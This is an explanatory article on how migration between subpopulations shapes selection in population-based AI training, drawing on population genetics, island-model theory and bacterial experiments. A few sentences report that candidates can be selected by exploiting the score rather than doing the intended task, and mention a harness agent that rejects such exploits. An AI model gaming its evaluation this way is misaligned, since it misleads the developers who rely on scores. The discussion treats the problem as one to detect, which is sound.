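# How exchange between subpopulations shapes which traits are selected in population-based AI training

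## Populations, scores and exchange

Population-based methods build AI systems by keeping many candidates at once. A candidate may be a neural network in training, a computer program, or a blend of existing networks. The method scores the candidates, makes new ones from those that scored well, drops some of the rest, and repeats this until the budget runs out. Many of these methods also divide the candidates into groups that develop separately and occasionally exchange members. This exchange might make selection faster, and it might also change which traits are selected, including traits that the developers never wanted. Most of the terms for distinguishing these two effects come from population genetics, the mathematical study of how variants spread through a population.

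### The common loop

Population-based methods repeat four steps: vary the candidates, score them, select the better ones and copy those. In population-based training (PBT), networks train in parallel. From time to time, the system replaces the weights (the numbers a network learns) and hyperparameters (settings that govern how it learns, such as the size of each update step) of a poorly scoring network with those of a better one. It then changes the copied hyperparameters slightly and continues training. In evolutionary program search, a language model rewrites programs that have scored well, and an evaluator runs and scores each new program. In evolutionary model merging, the system blends the weights of two trained networks and keeps the blend if it scores better than the worst network in its collection.

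*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) set out the standard method for population-based training (PBT). One version ranks the whole population, and each network in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%, then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2. In the paper's machine-translation run, 32 networks trained for 400,000 steps and could be replaced every 2,000 steps. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) apply the same scheme to eight language models learning puzzles and tool use, but copy more sparingly because their scores are noisy and frequent copying of weights makes the population too uniform.

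In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe a simple example of program search, in which the goal is to find a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The search alters a program that generates the graph, rather than altering the graph edge by edge, and the score is the number of edges minus a penalty for forbidden cycles. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) merge two parent models by cutting the list of weights at a random point, then mixing the parents' weights in one proportion before the cut and in the reverse proportion after it.

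The biological terms map onto these systems roughly as follows.

| | Population-based training | Program search | Model merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | A network with its weights and settings | A program | A merged network |
| Gene | A weight or a setting | A piece of code | A stretch of weights |
| Mutation | A random change to a setting | An edit by a language model | Random noise on the weights, or none |
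| Generation | The interval between two chances to copy | One round of choosing, rewriting and scoring | One merge and its test |

The last row is the loosest match because the members of a PBT population may not all share a generation. They usually train at different speeds and copy one another at different moments.

### Fitness and the selection equation

The LibreTexts biology textbook chapter *One Locus Models of Selection* equates a genotype's absolute fitness with the number of offspring a carrier can expect to leave. In AI search, fitness means the score that determines what the system copies. The selection coefficient, s, is the relative fitness advantage of one variant over another. If the ordinary variant leaves one copy per generation, the better one leaves 1 + s on average.

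Let p be the better variant's share of the population. Its share in the next generation, p′, follows from an equation in ICTS's *Selection Notes 2*, a handout for a population genetics course:

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps)

The numerator represents the better variant's copies and the denominator represents all copies, since p(1 + s) + (1 − p) = 1 + ps. The equation is simpler in terms of odds, because the ratio of the better variant to the rest, p/(1 − p), grows by a factor of 1 + s every generation.

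A variant with a 10% advantage (s = 0.1) that starts at 1% of the population reaches 1.1% after one generation, 2.6% after ten, and nearly 10% after 25. It passes one half in generation 49 and 99% in generation 97. Its share grows slowly while it is rare, quickly in the middle, and slowly again at the end. With s = 1, meaning that the variant leaves twice as many copies as its rivals, it passes one half in generation 7 and 99% in generation 14. Takeover, which biologists call fixation, is the point at which one variant has replaced all others.

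How a score turns into s depends on the selection rule. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of PBT in which the chance that the system copies a network is proportional to the exponential of its score. If all networks copy at once and mutation is ignored, the selection equation holds exactly, with s = exp(d) − 1, where d is the gap between the two variants' scores. A gap of 0.1 gives s ≈ 0.105, and the higher-scoring variant takes 46 generations to go from 1% to one half. If the developer multiplies every score by ten without changing the networks, s rises to about 1.7 and the variant needs fewer than five generations.

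Under the ranking rule of Jaderberg and colleagues, the size of the gap does not matter. In a population of 40 networks that all copy at the same time, each of the bottom eight picks one of the top eight to copy. If one network starts with a trait that always puts its holders on top, the number of holders doubles each round on average, from one to two, four and then eight. From then on, holders fill the top group and gain eight places a round, so all 40 networks have the trait by round seven. These are averages, and in the first round there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the bottom eight picks the lone holder. The selection equation leaves out such luck, which matters more in smaller populations.

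### Where the analogy with biology fails

Networks in PBT pass on what they have learned, which biological organisms mostly do not. Between rounds of copying, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights that reduces a network's errors) changes every member, and the copies inherit the result. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore place PBT near "Lamarckian" algorithms, named after the naturalist who held that acquired characteristics are heritable. Borghi and colleagues recover the classical equations of selection and mutation from their model, but they make the strong assumption that learning is so much faster than copying that the weights settle completely for any given settings. In that limit, it no longer matters whose weights a network inherited. Real runs copy networks long before their weights settle, so a network's weights still depend on the earlier training it inherited.

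A trait can also become common in a population without being copied, because several networks learn it separately under the same training.

Something similar holds for program search with language models. Liang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoMaestro* that mutations in classical evolutionary algorithms are random, whereas a language model reads the parent program, reasons about it and proposes a deliberate edit. Isolated groups that use the same language model may therefore arrive at the same idea. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *AgenticEvolve*. In a task to recover a growth equation with a hidden frequency, three separate groups each ran their own scan over trial frequencies. Two found the exact form at their first submission and the third at its second.

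The deepest difference between AI search and natural selection is that in AI search the developer writes the score, usually as a substitute for something harder to measure. Fitness in nature is reproductive success itself, so it can't measure the wrong thing. In AI search, a candidate can be copied without doing what the developer intended. This problem is familiar enough that the search loop in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) includes a second AI agent to reject programs that exploit the evaluation.

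### Subpopulations and migration

In a well-mixed population, such as the ranking version of PBT above, every member competes with every other. A typical problem is premature convergence, which *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) describes as the population collapsing into copies of one solution, or of very similar ones, before the search has explored properly. A common remedy is to split the population into subpopulations, whose members mostly compete and reproduce among themselves. Computer scientists call these subpopulations islands, and biologists call them demes. Migration is the copying or moving of members from one subpopulation to another, and the migration rate, m, is the share of a subpopulation that migrants replace per generation.

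By default, DeepEvolve, the program-search system from *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), keeps up to 25 programs on five islands and can send each island's best program to neighbouring islands every 25 iterations. If one incoming program replaces one of an island's five programs, a fifth of the island changes at once. This gives an average migration rate of m = 0.008 per generation if each iteration counts as a generation.

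The migration topology is the pattern of which subpopulations may send to which others. They may form a ring and send only to neighbours, or each may send to all the others. *CodeEvolve* (2025) fixes the pattern in advance. According to the literature review in *TIDE* (2026), the pattern governs a trade-off between how quickly superior traits spread and how much local diversity survives.

Subpopulations can differ by chance, task, time horizon or score, and the kind of difference affects how well a migrant does. Sometimes only chance separates them. In AgenticEvolve every island starts from the same program, while *CUCo* (2026), a system for optimising code, goes a little further and starts each island from a different variant of a baseline program. Subpopulations can also specialise by task. Abrantes and colleagues begin one of their merging experiments with one network trained on the handwritten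 digits 0 to 4 and another trained on 5 to 9, and a developer could grow a subpopulation around each. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) the time horizon differs, because each subpopulation applies selection at its own interval, and the slower ones give settings with a late payoff more time to show a benefit. A developer might also score one subpopulation on accuracy and another on running time. A migrant faces the same test as before if only chance separates the groups, but if the task, horizon or score differs, a winner in one subpopulation may be mediocre in the next, and its s may even change sign.

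### Three kinds of exchange

What actually crosses from one candidate or subpopulation to another varies a good deal, and the word "exchange" hides this.

The simplest kind of exchange is to copy a whole member into another subpopulation. CUCo inserts the source code of each island's top programs, unchanged, into randomly chosen islands. This copies every part of a program, including any that did not contribute to its score.

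Recombination makes a new member from parts of two or more parents. Model merging does this with weights. In program search, a language model may read several parents and combine their ideas, in which case the model also determines what counts as a part. A single system can use both copying and recombination. In the method of Xu and colleagues, a weak learner copies all of the donor's weights, but for each setting it either takes the donor's value or keeps its own, with equal probability.

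Finally, subpopulations can share only information about what worked. AgenticEvolve comes close to this. Its islands form a ring, and the language-model agent that runs each island periodically receives one-line entries with the scores and descriptions of its neighbours' best programs. The agent decides whether to use them. The exchange is not limited to information, because the agent may also fetch the full code and adopt it outright.

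These differences affect how unwanted traits spread. A whole copy transfers every trait of the donor, recombination transfers some of them, and a description transfers only what the recipient can rebuild from it. The differences may also affect performance. Xu and colleagues condensed the final settings of one of their populations into a single fixed configuration and gave it to eight new learners that never copied one another. These learners did better than learners with the original settings but worse than the population that copied weights. The fixed configuration also removed the changes in settings during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of copying weights. Xu and colleagues still take this result, together with a run that changed settings without copying weights, as support for the view that passing on trained states is important.

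### What "faster" means

A claim that exchange speeds up selection can mean that a variant takes over in fewer generations, in less wall-clock time, or after fewer total evaluations. The selection equation describes change only over generations. Biologists face a similar problem. In *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, the selection coefficient for continuously growing populations is a rate per unit of time, so its value depends on how time is measured.

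A system can easily do well on one measure and badly on another. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one mathematical problem with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. With 20 threads the system beat the best published bound much sooner, but it needed more calls to the language model in total. In five of six comparisons, AgenticEvolve took at most 20 evaluations to match the final quality that OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, reached after 180 iterations. Yet with one of the three language models, a full run on a bin-packing task cost $4.48 against OpenEvolve's $0.69, because AgenticEvolve's agents experiment a great deal between evaluations. Peng and colleagues credit the gain to this experimenting, not to the exchange between islands. Xu and colleagues note that in PBT, comparing each learner's latest version favours learners that have used more computing,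 so they compare learners at equal running time.

### Speed and outcome

In a large population with a constant s, the better-scoring variant wins whenever s is positive. Splitting the population changes when that variant takes over but not which variant wins, because m does not appear in the selection equation. Exchange can change the winner only if one of the equation's assumptions fails. A small subpopulation may lose the better variant by chance. The best variant may be reachable only through a series of worse ones, so a population that converges early never reaches it. Traits may spread together, in which case a harmful one can benefit from the other's advantage. Or the subpopulations may apply different scores. None of these effects can be identified from a curve of rising scores alone, since a real improvement and a trick that fools the scoring produce the same curve if they have the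 same s.

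## How fast a winning variant spreads between subpopulations

In the simplest case, a variant scores better than its rivals in every subpopulation. The time it takes to spread through all of them consists of the time it needs to take over a subpopulation after arriving and the time a copy needs to become established in the next one.

### Takeover within one subpopulation

The odds of the better variant grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation, so the time to takeover depends on how far the odds have to rise. A single copy among N members starts with odds of about 1/N. When only one rival is left the odds are about N, so they have to grow by a factor of N². Solving (1 + s)^t = N² gives t = 2 ln N / ln(1 + s), which for small s is close to

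t ≈ (2/s) ln N

A sweep, the biologists' term for a variant's whole rise from one copy to takeover, takes about 138 generations when N = 1,000 and s = 0.1. Population size has little effect because the sweep time depends on N only through its logarithm. A population of 8,000 needs about 180 generations, only 42 more. The variant takes about half of the sweep to become common.

This calculation, like the selection equation, ignores the chance that the first copy of a better variant leaves no descendants. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* compares several models of population growth and finds that in very large populations the chance of takeover tends to 2s in all of them. With s = 0.1, roughly four out of five new copies of a better variant therefore disappear, usually while they are still rare. The survivors tend to be copies that had early luck, so they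 become common sooner than the simple formula implies. For large populations, *The fixation time of a strongly beneficial allele in a structured population* (Greven, Pfaffelhuber and colleagues, 2014) gives (2/s) ln(Ns), which is 92 generations in the example. With only 1,000 members, the average lies between 92 and 138. The calculations below use the simpler formula, so they somewhat overestimate the time for both divided and undivided populations.

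### From one subpopulation to the next

Suppose that the subpopulations form a one-way ring, in which each receives migrants from a single neighbour. Once the variant has taken over that neighbour, Nm carriers arrive per generation on average. Each has a chance of about 2s of founding a lineage that takes over. Successful migrants therefore arrive at a rate of 2sNm per generation, and the average wait for the first is

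1/(2sNm)

In subpopulations of 1,000 with s = 0.1, the wait is 50 generations at m = 0.0001, when one migrant arrives every ten generations. The wait falls to half a generation at m = 0.01, when ten migrants arrive every generation.

If the variant appears in one of eight such subpopulations arranged in a ring, and migrants leave only after takeover is complete, it needs eight sweeps and seven waits to spread to all of them. That takes about 1,455 generations at m = 0.0001 and 1,109 at m = 0.01, compared with about 180 for one well-mixed population of 8,000. Under this assumption, a hundredfold increase in migration shortens the spread by less than a quarter.

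In reality migrants leave throughout the sweep, so both ring figures are upper bounds, and the one for m = 0.01 is very loose. Greven and colleagues confirm an older estimate that, when many migrants move per generation, the first successful one leaves about (1/s) ln(1 + s/m) generations after the variant appears. At m = 0.01 this is only 24 generations, when the variant is still rare in its home subpopulation. Seven such steps plus one final sweep take about 306 generations. Migrants are too few for this estimate to apply at m = 0.0001. The variant usually has to become common first, which takes half a sweep, and the first successful migrant leaves another 50 generations later. The total is then about 970 generations, roughly three times as long as at m = 0.01.

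Raising m saves little more time once m is about as large as s. At m = 0.1, each of the seven steps adds a wait of 7 generations, so a higher rate could save at most 49 generations in total. Greven and colleagues prove that when m and s are of the same order, a variant takes as long to spread through a large divided population as through an undivided one, apart from lower-order terms. They conjecture that the same holds for higher rates.

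Below that point, the number of steps to the farthest subpopulation matters a lot. Suppose each of the eight subpopulations draws its migrants equally from the other seven instead of from one neighbour. Each link then carries a seventh as many migrants, and the wait at m = 0.01 rises from 24 generations to about 43. But the variant has to cross only one link to reach any subpopulation, so the total falls to about 181 generations, almost the same as in an undivided population.

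Abbara, Pagani and colleagues (2024), in *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs*, simulated this kind of spread among four subpopulations of ten million bacteria each. One subpopulation started with 10,000 mutants that had a large growth advantage. The mutants' share of the total population rose almost exactly as it did in a well-mixed population when migration was frequent, but rose in steps when migration was rare. It paused at one quarter, when the mutants had filled their first subpopulation but had not yet established themselves in another. When the subpopulations formed a star, with one hub and three outer "leaves", and the mutants started in a leaf, the share paused again at one half, because the mutants had to take over the hub before they could reach the other leaves. A flat stretch in a curve of average scores can therefore mean that a better variant has not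 yet established itself in the next subpopulation, and that the average will rise again without any new discovery.

Slower spread does not necessarily lower a variant's chance of winning. If every subpopulation sends out as many migrants as it takes in, the chance that a variant eventually takes over depends only on its initial share of the whole population, not on where members are or how often they move. Population geneticists have known this since the 1970s as Maruyama's theorem. The theorem can fail when migration is asymmetric, as in a star-shaped network with more migration into the hub than out of it.

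### The island model in computing

Computer scientists usually make migration selective, which changes how fast a winning variant spreads. *Analysis of Speedups in Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization* (Lässig and Sudholt, 2011) sets out the standard algorithm, in which each island repeats the following steps.

1. It picks a member at random and makes a mutated copy.
2. The copy replaces the island's worst member if it scores at least as well.
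3. Every τ generations, the island sends a copy of its best member to each neighbour. The number τ is the migration interval.
4. The best arrival replaces the worst member of the receiving island if it scores higher.

In biology, migrants are a random sample, and most carriers of a good variant die out after arriving. Here the best member always travels and a better arrival always stays, so the factor 2s drops out of the waiting time and each step takes at most one migration interval. The program-search system DeepEvolve, for example, has five islands and a migration every 25 iterations. If its islands form a two-way ring, a program that outscores all others can be copied to every island in two migrations, at most 50 iterations after its discovery. Its descendants take longer to fill each island.

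A developer can slow the spread by lengthening the interval between migrations, sending fewer members at a time or removing links, and these choices interact. The algorithm in *An Island-Based Parallel Biased Random-Key Genetic Algorithm* (2026), which plans how to pack cargo into trailers, can link its islands in a ring or link every island to every other. With the same interval and number of migrants, the fully linked islands can all receive an improvement in one migration, whereas the ring may need several.

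Full connection, in which every island is linked directly to every other, spreads a winning variant fastest. Ruciński, Izzo and Biscani (2010), in *On the Impact of the Migration Topology on the Island Model*, cite a proof by Erick Cantú-Paz that full connection is optimal for parallel genetic algorithms under certain assumptions, including free communication. But with 1,024 islands, full connection needs 1,047,552 one-way links, while a hypercube, in which each island has ten neighbours, needs 10,240. Ruciński and colleagues also warn against "flooding" an island with outsiders so often that its own algorithm stops working properly.

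### Parallel time and total work

Takeover times describe how fast an existing solution spreads. A search also has to find the next improvement, and extra islands can help with that. Lässig and Sudholt (2012), in *General Upper Bounds on the Running Time of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, analyse discovery and spread together. They sort all possible solutions into levels by score and assume that an island never loses its best solution, so its level never falls. If a single island on a given level has probability q of finding something better in one generation, it needs at most 1/q generations on average to leave that level. Adding these bounds over all levels gives an upper bound on the average length of the whole run.

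With μ islands, those still on lower levels contribute little until the best solution reaches them. In a one-way ring with migration in every generation, the solution reaches one more island each generation, so after k generations about k islands are searching for the next improvement. Together they need about 1/(kq) further generations to find it. This equals k when k = 1/√q, so if the ring has at least that many islands, the total wait is at most about 2/√q. The ring therefore reduces the waiting time to roughly its square root. On a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join, the solution spreads in two dimensions and the wait shrinks to roughly its cube root.

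The table applies the bounds to an improvement that each island has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding per generation. There are 100 islands, each evaluates one candidate per generation, and migration happens every generation.

| Topology | Bound on the average wait | Generations | Total evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One island | 1/q | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One-way ring | 2/√q + 1/(μq) | 300 | 30,000 |
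| Torus | 3/∛q + 1/(μq) | 165 | 16,500 |
| All-to-all | 1 + 1/(μq) | 101 | 10,100 |

The number of generations is what Lässig and Sudholt call parallel time, and the number of evaluations is the total work. They call a speedup linear when μ islands cut the parallel time by a factor of order μ, which keeps the total work of the same order as for one island. The bounds give a linear speedup as long as the term for spreading the solution is no larger in order than the term for the shared search. For the ring in the example, the limit is around 100 islands. Going from 100 to 10,000 islands would cut the bound on parallel time only from 300 generations to 201, while raising the bound on total work from 30,000 evaluations to about two million.

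Infrequent migration reduces the benefit. If a solution crosses a given link with probability p per generation, the first term for the ring becomes 2/√(pq). With p = 0.01, the bound in the example rises from 300 generations to 2,100. If p is smaller than q, so that improvements appear more often than solutions cross a link, the method cannot be used to prove a speedup.

The number of islands worth having also depends on how solutions are scored. Lässig and Sudholt (2011) show this for sorting n objects by random exchanges and moves. If the score is the number of pairs in the right order, they can guarantee a linear speedup only up to about log n islands, in any topology. If the score is the number of objects in the right place, the guarantee extends to about √n log n islands on a ring and about n log n when every island is connected to every other. The known bound for a single island is the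 same under either score, and both results assume that it is tight.

A developer can vary the number of islands during a run. In *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Lässig and Sudholt double the number after every generation without an improvement and return to one island after a success. The expected wait for an improvement then falls below log₂(1/q) + 2 generations, and the expected work is at most 2/q evaluations. For the 1-in-10,000 improvement, that is about 15 generations and at most 20,000 evaluations. The scheme relies on every island being connected to every other and on processors that can be switched on and off with little overhead.

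In practical systems, too, running islands in parallel saves time but not total work, and it adds some overhead. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes a search in which language models construct input variables for a predictor. Spreading a fixed number of candidates evenly over parallel islands divides the time per generation by about the number of islands, but the total evaluation work stays the same, apart from a small amount of extra work for transfers. In tests with 4 to 25 islands, *Island-Based Evolutionary Computation with Diverse Surrogates and Adaptive Knowledge Transfer* (2025) reports a speedup that generally grew more slowly than the number of islands. One likely reason is that an island locks its model of the problem during an update, so other islands that need the model have to wait.

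All these bounds treat fast spread as an advantage because they assume that an island on a lower level contributes nothing. But Lässig and Sudholt also give a problem in which rare migration is far better because it keeps the islands different from one another for longer.

### When good variants compete

In a large population, a second good variant may appear before the first has taken over. If members reproduce only by copying, no member can inherit the two variants from different parents, so the two lineages compete and at least one variant is lost or has to arise again. Biologists call this clonal interference. It is especially common in asexual populations, and microbes and viruses often show it because their populations are large and mutate quickly. An AI system that only copies whole members is asexual in the same sense. Recombination can bring the two variants together in one member.

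A rough count shows when interference matters. Let U be the chance that a member acquires a new variant of advantage s in one generation. Variants that survive their early luck then appear at a rate of about 2sNU. Over a sweep of (2/s) ln N generations, this gives

4NU ln N

further successful variants. The advantage s cancels out, because stronger variants survive more often but also finish their sweeps sooner. In the well-mixed population of 8,000 with U = 1 in 100,000, the count is about three. In the ring with m = 0.01 the sweep lasts 306 generations instead of 180, and the count rises to about five. These figures overstate the competition, since some of the new variants arise in members that already carry the first one and simply add to its advantage, and late arrivals face tougher rivals. But the direction is clear: a division that slows each sweep gives rivals more time to appear.

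This agrees with the common view among biologists, summarised in *Clonal interference, genetic variation and the speed of evolution in structured populations*, that population structure increases interference and slows evolution while preserving more variation. Interference also lowers the chance that a given good variant takes over, and the winners tend to be the variants with the largest advantages. In an irregular network, the place of origin matters too. In simulations in *Origins of the Fittest*, the winning variants start in places where they can spread widely within a time set by the mutation rate. A good variant that starts in a remote part of the network may meet a better one before it spreads beyond that part.

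### Experiments with microbes

Most laboratory experiments have found that subdivision slows adaptation. *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Chakraborty and Kassen, 2026) lists six such studies, on organisms that include a virus, *E. coli* and yeast. In the yeast study, Kryazhimskiy, Rice and Desai (2012) evolved 976 asexual populations with several degrees of subdivision. The subdivided populations adapted more slowly, even though they kept more genetic variety, which could have helped them find rarer and better combinations. On average, even their best subpopulations did not find fitter genotypes than the well-mixed populations did. In this experiment, spreading good mutations quickly helped adaptation more than searching more widely. Chakraborty and Kassen cite one exception, in which divided populations adapted faster. They attribute this to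 division letting those populations explore higher fitness peaks, meaning better combinations of traits that no small change improves.

Chakraborty and Kassen instead asked whether the pattern of connections matters once a population is divided. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in a low dose of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for about 100 generations. They used 64 metapopulations, each made up of four connected subpopulations, or patches. In half of the metapopulations, the patches formed a star, with three times as much migration into the hub as out of it. In the other half, all four patches exchanged cells equally. Chakraborty and Kassen call this second arrangement well-mixed, but it was still divided into patches, so the experiment does not compare divided with undivided populations. To vary the mutation supply, which is the product of the migration rate and the rate at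 which new mutations arise in a subpopulation, they combined large or small populations with high or low migration. They ran eight replicates of each combination for each arrangement.

In small populations, where the supply was lower, the stars adapted up to 1.5 times as fast. Fitness was measured by growth rate and by the density the bacteria reached when growth stopped, and the evidence is stronger for density. The difference between star and well-mixed populations was 1.53 standard deviations for density (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 2.47, p < 0.01) and 0.93 for growth rate, where the interval just includes zero (−0.04 to 1.89, p = 0.06). In large populations, the arrangement made no detectable difference to either measure (p = 0.95 for growth rate and 0.60 for density).

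Population size seems to have mattered more than migration. The large populations with low migration and the small ones with high migration both received about 1,000 migrant cells per millilitre, but only the small ones benefited from the star network. Among populations of the same size, the migration rate had no detectable effect on the comparison.

Chakraborty and Kassen suggest two reasons for the stars' lead. The hub collects good mutants from the leaves, so a mutant is less likely to disappear by chance when it enters a new patch. A leaf receives cells only from the hub, so its own mutants face less competition. Genetic data partly support these explanations. Small stars contained more bacteria with large gains in fitness than small well-mixed metapopulations did, and their replicates more often had mutations in the same genes, as one would expect if the most beneficial mutations regularly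 spread. The direct test of interference gave weaker evidence, because stars had fewer competing mutations on average but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

An earlier experiment by Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen (2023) had a similar result. They introduced one type of resistant mutant into a leaf, at about one cell in a thousand, and at low migration rates it spread faster through a star than through a fully connected set. Abbara and colleagues built their simulation to match that experiment, but found that the mutants spread no faster through the star at similar migration rates. With so many mutants at the start, takeover was practically certain in any arrangement. They suspect that some other effect influenced the laboratory result.

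The 2026 finding that bacteria adapted faster in small stars does not fit the standard models either. In models where each generation replaces the last all at once, the arrangement of patches hardly affects the chance of takeover, and takeover is almost always fastest in well-mixed populations. In models where members die and reproduce one at a time, a star can raise a good mutant's chance of takeover, but takeover then takes longer. In the evaluation published with *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the editor calls the evidence convincing but leaves open how it relates to existing theory.

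## Why partial isolation can find what a mixed population misses

Dividing a population mostly slows the spread of a variant that beats its rivals from the start. Division can help when the best solution lies across a fitness valley, where reaching it requires passing through worse variants. Selection removes these intermediates most reliably in a large, well-mixed population. In a small subpopulation, an intermediate may survive by luck and lead to the better solution, which migration can then carry to the other subpopulations. In such cases, exchange affects which variant wins as well as when.

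*A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* (Coyne, Barton and Turelli, 1997) gives a hypothetical example with two genes. Animals with one version of both genes are well camouflaged and have a fitness of 0.8. Animals with the other version of both are equally well camouflaged but more fertile, with a fitness of 1. Mixed types are conspicuous to predators and have a fitness of only 0.4 or 0.2. A population at 0.8 cannot reach 1 by selection alone, because the first step at least halves fitness.

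### Wright's theory and Fisher's objection

The geneticist Sewall Wright set out the mathematics of this problem in 1931 and a non-mathematical version in 1932. He pictured a landscape in which height stands for fitness, and asked how a species could "continually find its way from lower to higher peaks". His answer, the shifting balance theory, has three phases.

1. Genetic drift, meaning random change in how common each variant is, carries a small subpopulation down into a valley and across it.
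2. Selection within that subpopulation takes it up the new peak.
3. The fitter subpopulation sends out more migrants than the others, and these draw its neighbours to the higher peak until the whole species has reached it.

The first phase needs small groups. In the simplest case, two versions of a gene are equally good, but individuals with one copy of each have a fitness of 1 − δ. Wright found that the chance that a subpopulation of size N switches from one version to the other is roughly proportional to e^(−Nδ). With δ = 0.01, this factor is 0.37 for 100 members and less than 0.00005 for 1,000.

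R. A. Fisher, another founder of population genetics, thought that ordinary selection in large populations explains most adaptation. He doubted that true peaks are common, because on a true peak every possible change lowers fitness, and this becomes less likely as the number of traits grows. On this view, a population can usually find a ridge that leads upwards without any loss of fitness. But Coyne and colleagues point out that the number of candidate peaks may grow even faster than the chance of each being a true peak shrinks. If fitness were assigned to genotypes at random, the number of local peaks would rise exponentially with the number of genes. A follower of Fisher can reply that peaks turn into ridges because similar genotypes usually have similar fitness and the landscape keeps changing.

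Whether a valley exists also depends on how much a single change can alter. If one mutation could alter both coat-colour genes, there would be no valley to cross. The same is true if one program edit can change two dependent functions.

### The dispute over the theory

Coyne and colleagues side with Fisher. They accept that the first two phases can occur but doubt that populations often need drift to move between peaks. One of their examples is a burnet moth that mimics one species in central Europe and another in Italy. The two patterns differ in two genes, and the races meet in a narrow zone in Austria where most mixed forms do badly. But one mixed form looks fairly similar to the species mimicked in Italy. Where that species is common, the mixed form may be fit enough that no valley separates the two patterns, so selection alone could have produced the change.

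Their main objection concerns the third phase. A gene that is useful everywhere can spread from a few carriers, even across geographic barriers. A new peak spreads less easily because its genes are at a disadvantage where they are rare, since they mostly end up in unfit mixtures there. A slight variation in population density can stop its advance. Wright's extra migrants from fitter groups would add little. If the new peak has a small advantage s, selection moves it forward at a rate of order s, while the extra migration adds only an effect of order s². Recombination also tends to break up good combinations from different subpopulations before they can be joined. Coyne and colleagues also find that artificial selection experiments do not show a greater response in subdivided populations than in large undivided ones.

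Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied in 1998 with *The theories of Fisher and Wright in the context of metapopulations*. Its subtitle, "When nature does many small experiments", captures the appeal of Wright's idea. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (2000) answered this reply and another by Steven Peck and colleagues, but did not change their verdict. In *Teaching Evolution*, Coyne reports that the 1997 critique led Wright's colleague James Crow to stop accepting the theory, but admits to being a biased judge of the critique's influence.

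Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Plutynski notes in *Parsimony and the Fisher–Wright debate* that Fisher's modern followers appeal explicitly to parsimony. Coyne and colleagues treat ordinary selection as the default explanation, and count a case in Wright's favour only if it shows all three phases and rules out ordinary selection. This standard is defensible for a theory of how most adaptations arose, but a developer only needs to know whether dividing the population can help a particular search.

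The critique leaves that narrower question largely open. Coyne and colleagues compare Wright's process to simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts worse solutions often at first and then less and less. They say the similarity supports the theory's potential importance, although they see no reason to think that natural populations behave like search algorithms. Some of their objections are also weaker for an island algorithm that copies whole members between islands and always sends the best. These copies cannot mix with local members to produce unfit combinations, and the developer decides where they go. If the islands recombine their members, the objection that mixing breaks up good combinations still applies.

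### A valley with one intermediate

In *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, Bitbol and Schwab (2014) ask whether dividing a population can help without Wright's additional assumptions. In their model, fitter subpopulations neither grow larger nor send out more migrants. The model has D subpopulations of N members each. Members reproduce by copying, and migration swaps random members between random subpopulations.

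The model has three genotypes. The starting genotype has fitness 1, the intermediate 1 − δ, and the final one 1 + s. Each copy has a small chance U of mutating to the next genotype in the series. A population can cross the valley in two ways:

- **Takeover in sequence.** The intermediate replaces the starting genotype by luck. The final genotype then arises and replaces the intermediate.
- **Tunnelling.** The final genotype arises while intermediates are still a small minority, and takes over directly. The population as a whole never enters the valley.

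Small populations usually cross in sequence and large ones by tunnelling. The chance that a single new intermediate takes over a population of N members is about

p = δ / (e^(Nδ) − 1)

which falls steeply as N grows. The chance that it leads to a successful tunnelling is about Us/δ in a deep valley, whatever the size of the population. A new intermediate leaves roughly 1/δ descendants before its lineage dies out, each has a chance U of producing the final genotype, and the final genotype takes over with a chance of about s. (That is half the 2s used for earlier estimates, because members here reproduce and die one at a time.)

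Bitbol and Schwab's main example has seven subpopulations of about 321 members each, with δ = 0.006, s = 0.3 and U = 0.000008. A new intermediate has about a 1 in 980 chance of taking over its subpopulation. In an undivided population of the same total size, about 2,250 members, its chance of taking over is roughly 1 in 120 million. The undivided population therefore relies on tunnelling, which succeeds for about 1 in 2,500 intermediates. New intermediates arise at the same overall rate in both arrangements, but each intermediate is about two and a half times as likely to lead to a crossing in the divided population. This estimate is rough because the tunnelling formula assumes a deeper valley than the one in the example.

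The divided population also benefits from making several independent attempts. If each subpopulation has a small chance c of crossing in any generation, it takes 1/c generations on average to cross. The chance that at least one of D subpopulations crosses in a given generation is about Dc, so the first crossing takes about 1/(Dc) generations, D times sooner than the average for a single subpopulation. This holds provided that the step from the intermediate to the final genotype is short compared with the first step.

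Having a fast "champion" is not enough for a gain, since an undivided population has D times as many members looking for the final genotype. Division helps only if

average crossing time of one isolated subpopulation < D × crossing time of the undivided population

Subpopulations large enough to tunnel do not meet this condition. Tunnelling time is inversely proportional to population size, so each of the D subpopulations takes D times as long as the undivided population, and the champion is only as fast as the undivided population. The subpopulations have to be small enough for a harmful intermediate to take over by chance.

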